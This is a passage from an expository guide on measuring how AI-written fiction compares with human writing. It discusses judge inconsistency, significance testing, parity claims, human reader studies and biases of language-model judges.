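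Judges can also contradict themselves on a single prompt. A judge is *transitive* if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the AlpacaEval prompts, with 20 models as competitors and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They looked closely at four sets of three models, chosen to have large or small gaps in strength. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the gaps were large and on 8.5% when all three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% in all four sets. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give non-transitive preferences 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons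 are non-transitive.

Later experiments used other kinds of text and counted violations differently:

- Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had models compare responses to 580 prompts and looked for contradictions within sets of four or five responses. They also counted it as a violation if the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) checked for cycles in three models' judgements of long answers to questions.
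- Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare texts by people: 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays.
- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. They checked a set of three summaries only if the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs.

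| Experiment | Judge | What counted as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive preferences | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Non-transitive preferences | 21–23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Cycles and inconsistent ties | 15.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Cycles | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | Cycles | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Cycles | 15.3% |
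| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | Cycles | 0% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | Inconsistent ties | 3.6–29.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | Cycles, after the check for order | 0–1.7% |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Brocai and Becker point out that inconsistent ties are often reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the judge may miss both differences but still notice that A is better than C. Wang and colleagues also found that ties caused most violations. They cut the rate to 4.4% by adding up the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders and choosing the outcome with the highest total.

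The low rate in the summary experiment comes from fewer than half of the sets of three. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets passed the check for order, depending on the judge and the layout of the instructions. For the rest, the judge had no stable ranking that could be tested for cycles.

Averaging over many prompts removes most of the contradictions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of their 20 models when the judge saw each pair in both orders. When the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order, a few cycles appeared. Overall rankings can also stay nearly the same when the judge changes. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two judge models compare the jokes of nine models directly, and the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs of models.

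The sizes of win rates are less predictable than their order. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of these win rates has a standard error of at most 1.8 points, and some of the discrepancy may be due to chance.

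Small discrepancies like this can reorder models of similar strength. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, each time by win rate against a different one of them. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, though ordinary sampling error would also have moved some of them. Using all the direct comparisons brought the ranking closer to the one based on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With an adjustment for answer length, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

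*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected orderings of two models, mostly by win rate against a fixed opponent, and repeated each evaluation ten times with each judge. Eight of the 15 orderings held under every judge. Of the other seven, three failed because the judges disagreed, two because a judge's own results changed between runs, and two because every judge reversed the expected order.

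None of these experiments compared models by testing each against the same human-written text. The problem could be worse in that setup, because a judge comparing a model's story with a person's may react mainly to the features that distinguish AI writing from human writing, and those features help little in choosing between two AI stories.

### When to compare the systems directly

If a publisher wants to know whether system A or system B more often writes something better than its current authors do, the right measure is the paired difference in the systems' win rates against those authors. If it has already decided to use AI and wants to know which system's stories readers prefer, it should have readers compare A's stories with B's.

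With two systems, a researcher can run both the paired test and a direct comparison. The direct comparison needs 200 more pairs of stories but no new human writing. It is not necessarily more sensitive than the paired test. If A won 57% of the direct comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the result would be two standard errors above 50%, about the same as in the paired test with a correlation of 0.5. But the direct comparison would show which system judges prefer without assumptions about how they compare stories with a third text.

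Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against ranking systems that have each been compared only with human-written texts. This advice is sound when the claim is that system A writes better than system B. It is too strict when the claim is only that A beats these human texts more often than B does, which the paired test supports.

For ten systems, comparing every pair on 200 prompts takes 9,000 pairs of stories, compared with 2,000 if each faces only the human references. The researcher can then check whether the direct results fit a single ranking at all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a measure that Kendall and Smith introduced for human judges, the *coefficient of consistency*:

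$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of sets of three systems that form a cycle, and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Ten systems form 120 sets of three, of which at most 40 can be cycles. Twelve cycles would give a coefficient of 0.7, and no cycles would give 1.

A high coefficient does not make a ranking reliable. Pokharel and colleagues had three models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama's choices had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. A judge's choices could in principle be free of cycles on every run and still produce a different ranking each time.

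### Comparing many systems at once

Ten systems make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would differ significantly on average (45 × 0.05 = 2.25). These false positives tend to occur together, because a system that does well by chance on the chosen prompts will appear to beat several others. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore roughly 60%, which is lower than the 90% for 45 independent tests but still far above 5%.

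The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so the gap has to be about 3.3 standard errors. At a paired standard error of 3.3 points, the required gap rises from 6.5 points to 11. If A and B were two of ten systems, their 7-point gap would no longer be significant at any correlation in the table above.

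*Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Brocai and Becker used this method to test whether five measures of a judge's consistency predict how well it reproduces human rankings. Judges with more non-transitive verdicts did worse, with a correlation of −0.61 and a corrected p-value of 0.174. The original p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant if this had been the only test, but the method multiplied it by four because it was the second smallest of five. The only measure that remained significant was how consistently a judge chose between texts that people had rated far apart.

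Researchers should test only the comparisons they need, because each extra test lowers the Bonferroni threshold. Someone comparing one new system with nine older ones runs nine tests, so the threshold is 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. They must choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the two systems whose results differ most and testing only that pair requires the same correction as testing all 45 pairs.

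The top system's measured win rate also tends to overstate its true win rate, because ranking first usually reflects luck as well as quality. If ten systems all had a true win rate of 50% and their item scores had a correlation of 0.5, the highest measured win rate on 200 prompts would be about 54% on average. Retesting the leader on new prompts gives an estimate without this bias.

### Claims of parity

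A win rate of 50% on 200 prompts without ties has a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. This result is consistent with parity but does not establish it, because the interval includes true win rates such as 44% and 56%.

Finding no significant difference is especially weak evidence of parity when the sample is small. Suppose a model's true win rate is 40%, so people clearly prefer the human texts. With 20 prompts, an exact test at the 5% level would find no significant difference about 87% of the time. If that result counted as parity, researchers could usually report parity for this model just by using so few prompts.

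An *equivalence test* assumes that two systems differ by a meaningful amount unless the data rule that out. The researcher first decides what difference is too small to matter, for example 5 points in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out a true win rate of 45% or lower and one of 55% or higher. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the study supports equality within 5 points. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

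For a margin $\delta$ and an 80% chance of success when the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of independent items needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.645 is for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.282 is larger than the usual 0.84 because both tests have to succeed. With a variance of 0.25, a margin of five points requires about 860 items, ten points about 215, and three points about 2,400. With 200 prompts, the five-point test could not succeed even if the model won exactly 100 times, because the 90% interval would run from 44% to 56%. If the true win rate is 52%, the five-point test requires about 1,700 items, because 52% is only three points below the upper limit of 55%.

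The best-known dispute about parity concerned translation. In March 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese original. The paper defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations, and stated that parity did not mean the machine was better or free of errors.

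That August, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) reported a new evaluation of the same translations. Professional translators chose between the human and machine versions, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole news article. Four judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese text. Four others saw only the English and judged which was better written. The researchers left out articles in the test set that were originally written in English.

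The table shows how often the translators preferred the human version when they didn't call a tie:

| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%), p = 0.24 | 104 of 178 (58%), p < 0.05 |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%), p < 0.01 | 99 of 143 (69%), p < 0.001 |

Like the crowd workers, the professionals found no significant difference in how well human and machine translations of single sentences conveyed meaning. When they judged whole articles on meaning, they preferred the human translations. Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In one six-sentence article, the human translator always rendered an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

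A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences do not by themselves show that context matters. Compared directly, the two shares differ by 13 points on meaning, about 2.5 standard errors if all the ratings are independent. On the quality of the English, they differ by 8 points, only 1.4 standard errors, but the human translations were already ahead on that measure for single sentences.

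The four translators rated the same 50 articles, so their ratings, including the 178 verdicts on meaning, are not fully independent. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.13 to 0.32. Using those figures as a rough correlation between verdicts on the same article raises the p-value for meaning in whole articles to between 0.05 and 0.1. The preference for the human translators' English is strong enough to remain significant.

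Läubli and colleagues pointed out that "parity" suggests evidence of equivalence, which the Microsoft team's definition did not require. They did not accuse the team of a mistake, since the two teams asked different people different questions. *Attaining the Unattainable?* also re-examined Microsoft's claim in August 2018, under conditions it described as fairer.

Studies of fiction can also use either excerpts or whole works. A judge who reads only the first page of each story cannot notice a later inconsistency, such as a character's name changing by the third page.

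## Human readers as judges

Different groups of readers can disagree about whether a model or a human wrote the better text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and ordinary readers to compare the same short passages. The trained writers chose the human passage almost three times as often as the AI passage, while the ordinary readers leaned towards the AI passage.

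### One set of passages, two kinds of reader

The human writers were 28 people from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, three of the writers each wrote a passage, working from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene the author had written. They earned $75 per passage and had no deadline.

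GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same instructions. This *prompted* condition had 150 pairs, each with a different human passage. The researchers also *fine-tuned* a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs.

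The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK. Three of the writers and about 20 of the other judges compared each pair of passages without knowing who had written which, and they had to choose one. In one task, they picked the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the real author's version and picked the passage closer to its style.

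| Condition | Question | Readers | Odds ratio | AI win rate | Win rate if the odds ratio were plain odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 12% |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 64% |
| Prompted | Style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 14% |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 84% |
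| Fine-tuned | Style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 94% |

The prompted win rates are averages over the three models. The trained readers chose Claude's passages 43% of the time for quality and those of the other two models 19% of the time. The general readers chose GPT-4o's passages most often, at 62%, and Gemini's least often, at 50%. These models are old, so their win rates are a poor guide to current ones. The gap between the two groups of readers is the more lasting result.

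An earlier analysis with fewer general readers found no significant gap between the groups after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the gap is clear for both quality and style.

### The odds ratios are squared

The last two columns of the table differ because of how Chakrabarty and colleagues arranged their data. A win rate of 74% means odds of about 2.9 to 1. Many readers would take an odds ratio of 8.16 to mean that the AI won eight times for every human win, which would be a win rate of 89%.

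According to the supplement, each judgement enters the analysis as two rows. The row for the passage the reader chose has a 1, and the row for the other passage has a 0. The analysis then divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With no ties, the second is just the first turned upside down, so for a win rate $p$

$$OR = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

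The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, and odds of 2.86 to 1 give a win rate of 74%, which matches the supplement's predicted probability of 0.741. The same calculation matches the other fine-tuned results, but it matches the prompted models' results only approximately because those odds ratios average over three models.

The odds ratios are correct under this definition but easy to misread. The paper describes the trained readers' verdicts on the prompted models as "six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts", but for quality these readers chose the human passage 73% of the time, 2.7 times as often as the AI passage.

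### Many judgements of few texts

The fine-tuned condition has 2,160 judgements of quality, but they cover only 90 pairs and 30 AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues clustered their standard errors by reader. This gives a standard error of about 3.0 points for the trained readers' 58% and 1.1 points for the general readers' 70%, close to what independent judgements would give.

The passages varied much more. Across the 30 imitated authors, the AI's win rate for quality ranged from 49% (Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee) to 93% (Cheryl Strayed). These 30 rates average 68%, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. The standard error is therefore 2.3 points, compared with 1.0 if all 2,160 judgements were independent, and the 95% interval is about 64% to 73%. That is still well above 50%, but the study is only about as precise as 400 independent judgements would be.

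In the supplement, the researchers describe repeated judgements by the same reader as the main source of dependence. The supplement has no results clustered by pair, imitated author or human writer. The researchers originally planned to use a model with a separate intercept for each reader and each prompt. They dropped it because the software often failed to fit it, and they report similar estimates when it did fit.

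The two-row format probably caused the problem. Every judgement contributes one 1 and one 0, so the outcomes for any reader or prompt average exactly one half, leaving no variation for a separate intercept to capture. Prompts differ in how often the AI passage wins, and modelling that would have required a separate effect of AI authorship for each prompt. The similar estimates therefore provide little reassurance about the standard errors.

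The trained readers' 58% for quality is the least secure result. Its published interval, 52% to 64%, treats the 270 judgements as independent, but three readers judged each pair and they usually agreed (kappa was 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement). Using kappa as a rough correlation between judgements of the same pair raises the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.67}$, or 1.53, to about 4.6 points. The interval then widens to roughly 49% to 67%, which includes parity, and it still does not account for each AI passage appearing in three pairs.

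By the same method, the trained readers' 74% for style is still about six standard errors above 50%. This is strong evidence that they found the fine-tuned passages closer to the originals, but much weaker evidence that they found them better written.

The human passages also come from few sources. The 28 writers produced all 150 of them, an average of between five and six each, and none of the paper's standard errors account for differences in skill between writers.

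Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the AI significantly beat the human writers on quality for 21 of the 30 authors. The confidence interval for each author rests on 72 judgements comparing a single AI passage with three human versions of the same scene. The result for Cheryl Strayed, for example, shows that readers liked that one passage, but it doesn't show how they would have judged another from the same model. Nine of the 72 judgements came from trained readers and 63 from general readers, so general readers account for 87.5% of each author's figure.

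The researchers also regenerated any AI passage that copied the author's words or left out part of the scene, and they used GPT-4o to correct grammar and logical slips. They describe no such step for the human passages. The win rates therefore apply to a fine-tuned model's output after some checking and editing, not to its raw output. A publisher might use a model in the same way.

### Expertise or taste

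Trained readers rejected the prompted passages, while general readers preferred them. Training may help people notice faults that others miss, in which case the general readers made a mistake. Or the two groups may want different things from a story, in which case neither is wrong.

The agreement figures seem at first to favor expertise:

| Condition | Question | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers |
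|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

These values mean that, when judging the quality of the fine-tuned passages, two trained readers picked the same passage about 84% of the time and two general readers about 63% of the time. If two general readers had chosen independently, each with a 70% chance of picking the AI passage, they would have agreed 58% of the time.

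The trained readers also gave similar reasons for their preferences. In one prompted passage imitating Tony Tulathimutte, GPT-4o compared a stretch of weeks to overcooked spaghetti and a set of email subject lines to tarot cards. Two of the three readers objected to the spaghetti, two objected to the tarot cards, and all three preferred the human version.

But agreement shows only that people share a standard. These readers came from a few similar programmes, which may have taught them to dislike the same things. Low agreement among general readers could come from either careless answers or real differences in taste. Showing some readers the same pair again a week later would help separate the two, because careless readers would change their answers more often than readers with unusual taste.

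Carelessness alone cannot explain the general readers' results, because random answers pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it. The general readers chose the prompted AI passages for quality 57% of the time, significantly more than half. They chose the fine-tuned passages 70% of the time, which is further from 50% than the trained readers' 58%. If they were mistaken about what they liked to read, they consistently erred in favour of the AI passages, which is hard to distinguish from preferring them.

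Chakrabarty and colleagues examined whether the ease of detecting AI passages explained readers' choices. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, the predicted chance that a trained reader would choose a passage for its quality fell from 69% to 31% as Pangram's score rose from 0.1 to 0.9. For general readers, it rose from 44% to 56%. High-scoring passages contained more clichés, which accounted for about 16% of the trained readers' penalty against these passages.

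The finding that detectable passages lost is largely the finding that AI passages lost, because Pangram scored nearly every human passage close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1. The estimated effect of the score on the trained readers' log-odds (−2.01) is practically the same as that of AI authorship (−2.02). The analysis therefore does not show whether readers recognised the AI's style and disliked it for that reason, or simply thought the writing was worse. After fine-tuning, only one AI passage in 30 was detectable, too few to show whether detectability still mattered.

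Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue for the explanation based on taste. They combined five earlier datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the predictions depended on most. They then sorted the readers into two groups by these features, without using information about expertise.

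The readers fell into two groups. One was mainly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and the other was mainly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on range of themes, rhythm and emotional variation. Literature students appeared in both. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

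Their data can't fully support that conclusion, because the groups of readers had read different stories:

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | How often readers preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Five short stories | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
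| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The critics compared AI with much better human writing than the business students did, so the AI would have done worse in the last two rows even if everyone had the same taste. The two groups of readers might also have appeared even if tastes didn't differ. If the human stories in one dataset have more varied moods than the AI stories, and everyone there prefers the human stories, then varied moods will predict those readers' choices whether or not they cared about mood. Marco and colleagues note that their method finds associations, not causes.

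Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs, so their study is better evidence that the groups really differ. The groups' win rates for the quality of the fine-tuned passages differ by 12 points. That gap would be about 2.4 standard errors even with the wider errors that allow for agreement on each pair, and without subtracting the chance variation the groups share from reading the same passages. But a real difference between the groups is compatible with both explanations. Win rates can establish what each group prefers, and someone still has to decide whose preference matters for the claim.

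### Telling readers who wrote the text

Readers' opinions also depend on who they think the author is. Raj, Berg and Seamans tested this for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. They showed participants texts written by ChatGPT and varied what they said about the author. Participants rated a text lower, and found it less authentic, when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average reduction of 6.2%. Changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration did not reliably lessen the effect.

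An effect of this size is easy to miss in a few experiments. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early version of the same research, found no meaningful effect for short stories and a negative effect only for emotional first-person poems. The penalty may also change as AI writing becomes more common. It had evidently not disappeared by August 2026, when *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) described readers who often rated AI stories higher until they learned who wrote them.

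A 6% drop in ratings can correspond to a drop of about 6 points in win rate, although the two measures are not equivalent. Suppose readers rate two equally good texts from 1 to 7, and an AI label lowers one text's rating by 0.3 points. If each rating also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5, the labelled text gets the higher rating about 44% of the time, excluding ties, instead of 50%. That difference is nearly twice system A's standard error of 3.3 points.

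Hiding the author's identity, or *blinding*, does not stop readers from guessing it. In Farrell's blind test with Italian short stories, one reader correctly identified both ChatGPT stories. She was a university teacher who regularly checked students' work for AI use. She gave the two stories 5 and 7 out of 10, and Farrell kept her scores. At least two participants also knew that Farrell studied AI-generated text.

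If a third of readers recognise the model's style and react as if they had seen an AI label that lowers the win rate by 6 points, the overall win rate falls by 2 points. The effect could be larger with trained readers if they recognise AI writing more often.

Some apparent prejudice may be a fair judgement of the writing. A reader who is tired of a certain kind of metaphor because chatbots overuse it is responding to the text. Another reader might enjoy a passage but mark it down because they suspect a machine wrote it. Both readers choose the human text, so a blind comparison records the same verdict for each.

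Asking readers to guess the author helps to some extent. The question should come after all the comparisons, because readers who are asked earlier will try to identify the author in the remaining ones. But the guesses may depend on what readers liked. In Farrell's experiments, library readers' ranking of three stories by enjoyment matched translation students' ranking of the same stories by how likely they were to be human-written. ChatGPT wrote the story at the top of both rankings. Two rankings of three stories would match by chance one time in six, but the result is still a reason not to treat a guess as a clean measure of recognition. A win rate calculated only from readers who guessed wrongly would therefore be misleading, since some of them may have called the AI text human because they preferred it.

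A better test randomly assigns readers to see correct labels, reversed labels or no labels. The difference in win rate between correct and reversed labels measures the effect of believed authorship, and the unlabelled group provides the usual blind win rate. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their entirely blind study cannot show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew the source. The win rate with correct labels is the relevant one for a publisher that has to disclose its use of AI.

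### Tired readers, smooth prose and chatbots

Reading two 450-word stories takes about four and a half minutes at 200 words a minute, so a batch of ten comparisons takes 45 minutes to read, before the reader writes anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but this excludes only extreme cases, because finishing both stories in that time would require reading 1,800 words a minute.

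Tired readers add random error, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. They may also choose whichever text is easier to read, which can consistently favor one side. Showing the pairs in a different random order to each reader spreads the tiredness evenly over the items but does not remove a shared preference for easy prose. Shorter batches are more effective than random ordering. Researchers can also compare the win rate in the first and second halves of each session to see whether readers changed how they judged.

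The wording of the question may also have encouraged readers to prefer smooth prose. The instructions for judging quality listed coherence, effectiveness and fluency, and defined fluency as "natural and smooth writing". Chatbots are good at smooth writing, and the instructions didn't mention originality or avoiding clichés. The trained readers saw the same question and still rejected the prompted passages, so the wording can't fully explain the preference. But general readers might have relied on it more because they had no professional standard of their own. A study could test this by asking half of the general readers only which passage they would rather keep reading.

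Readers also need to be fluent in English. A reader who is still learning it may prefer simpler sentences and fail to notice unnatural dialogue. The general readers in this study were all native-born residents of English-speaking countries, which makes their judgments more dependable but limits the result to such readers.

Paid online readers can also hand the task to a chatbot, which makes a language model one of the study's judges without the researchers knowing. Chakrabarty and colleagues required two or three sentences of explanation for every choice, ran the explanations through Pangram and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. They also flagged readers whose explanations were generic or contradicted their choice. These checks are worth copying, but no detector will catch a reader who asks a chatbot which passage is better and then explains its choice in their own words.

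Excluding readers can change the win rate, since those with little to say may have different tastes from those who write good explanations. Researchers should report how many readers they excluded under each rule and the win rate with and without those readers.

### Which readers, and how many

The readers should be the kind of people the claim is about. A bookseller who wants to know what customers would enjoy needs general readers, ideally people who already buy the genre in question, and a literary magazine needs editors. Using trained readers in place of customers does not make the result more accurate, and in the prompted condition it would have given the bookseller the wrong answer.

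It is better not to use the people who wrote the human references as judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues never had readers judge their own passages, but the trained readers had all done the same exercise, and a writer who has just imitated Han Kang has views on how to do it. They may notice faults that nobody else would, or favor solutions like their own. Recruiting a separate group with the same training avoids this possible bias.

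The number of readers per pair should depend on how much they agree. If $n$ independent pairs each have $k$ readers, and kappa ($\kappa$) stands in for the correlation between two readers of the same pair, the variance of the win rate is roughly

$$\text{Var}(W) \approx \frac{W(1-W)}{n}\left(\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{k}\right)$$

For 100 pairs and a win rate near 50%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

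| Kappa | 1 reader per pair | 3 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.41 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.67 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

When readers agree closely, a fourth reader's choice mostly repeats the first three, so the money is better spent on new pairs of texts. Each extra reader adds information about the typical reader's choice when readers disagree a lot.

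For a fixed number of judgements, one reader per pair always gives the smallest error, but new pairs require new human writing. If a pair costs $c_p$ and a judgement costs $c_j$, the most precise design for a given budget has about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_j}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

readers per pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for a human passage and $7.50 for a trained reader's comparison of quality. With kappas of 0.41 and 0.67, the formula gives between two and four trained readers. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so a comparison that takes six minutes costs $1.50. With kappas of 0.08 and 0.12, that makes 19 to 24 readers. The actual numbers, three and about 20, were therefore close to the best use of the money. The weakness was in the analysis, which treated judgements of the same pair as independent.

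These calculations leave out differences between readers in how often they prefer the AI, one of the variance components from earlier. With many readers doing a few comparisons each, such differences average out. With 28 readers they may not. A *two-way clustered* standard error allows for readers and pairs together:

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{by reader}}^2 + SE_{\text{by pair}}^2 - SE_{\text{independent}}^2$$

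The combined variance is the sum of the reader-clustered and pair-clustered variances minus the independent variance, which would otherwise be counted twice because the first two both include the ordinary random error. For the trained readers' verdicts on the quality of the prompted passages, the standard error is about 3.5 points clustered by reader, 2.8 clustered by pair (estimated from kappa) and 2.1 if the verdicts are treated as independent, so the combined error is about 4 points. The 73% preference for human writing is still far from parity.

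Studies should report a separate win rate, standard error and kappa for each group of readers, because a pooled win rate depends on how many judgements each group made. In the prompted condition, the AI won about 53% of the 3,300 quality judgements, 86% of which came from general readers. Weighting the two groups equally lowers its win rate to about 42%. Anyone who needs a single number should choose the weights before collecting the data, for example by estimating what share of a magazine's subscribers write fiction themselves.

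## Language models as judges

A language model can compare 200 pairs of stories in both orders without fatigue, and for far less than the $7.50 that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid a trained reader for one comparison. But a single model's biases are the same for every pair, and the standard error over prompts does not include them.

### Position

A model judge receives both texts in a single prompt and answers with a letter, A or B. Its answer can depend on which text came first, especially when it finds them about equally good. Researchers measure this effect by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position twice.

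Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined 27 sets of such comparisons by models released in 2024 or earlier. The judge picked the first text 11% of the time in one set and 92% in another. Position decided 40% of the items in the median set. A more recent judge was more consistent, keeping the same preference on quality for 83% of 30 story pairs when Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, reversed the order of the stories.

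Averaging over both orders gives a position-decided item a score of 0.5. If position decides a share $q$ of the items, and the model's text wins a share $c$ of the others, the win rate is

$$W = \frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,c$$

The more items position decides, the closer the win rate is to 50%. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, position decided 72% of the items, and its own text had a win rate of 63%. According to the formula, it picked its own text on about 96% of the other items. Other models gave the same descriptions a win rate about 20 points higher, because position decided only 26% of their items. On the other items, their verdicts were almost the same as Llama's.

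### Length

A longer text gives a judge more details to credit. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to write missing sections of research papers. Without a length limit, the models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, and this tended to raise their scores.

AlpacaEval added a correction for length in 2024, which Dubois and colleagues described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The method predicts the judge's verdicts from the difference in length, among other things, and then calculates what the win rate would be if the texts were equally long. A simplified version is

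$$\log\frac{W}{1-W} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{extra length}$$

where the corrected win rate uses $\alpha$ alone. Suppose system A's stories are 150 words longer than the human ones, and every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. The correction then lowers its win rate from 60% to about 53%.

A full correction for length treats any preference for longer texts as an error, but readers may share that preference. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit writing forum and found that the story with more upvotes was the longer one 65% of the time. A judge that picked the longer story equally often would have the same preference as those voters, but a full correction would remove it. The judge is biased only to the extent that it prefers longer texts more than readers do.

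Controlling length before anyone judges the texts is simpler than correcting for it afterward. Li and colleagues asked for sections within about 15% of the original's length, and strong models could comply. The correction is more useful when the texts already exist.

### AI text in general and the judge's own text

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models favor AI writing. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people picked them 36% of the time.

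The models might like AI text in general, or each might like its own. Żatuchin separated the two by modelling the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ picks the text of writer $i$ over the human one:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

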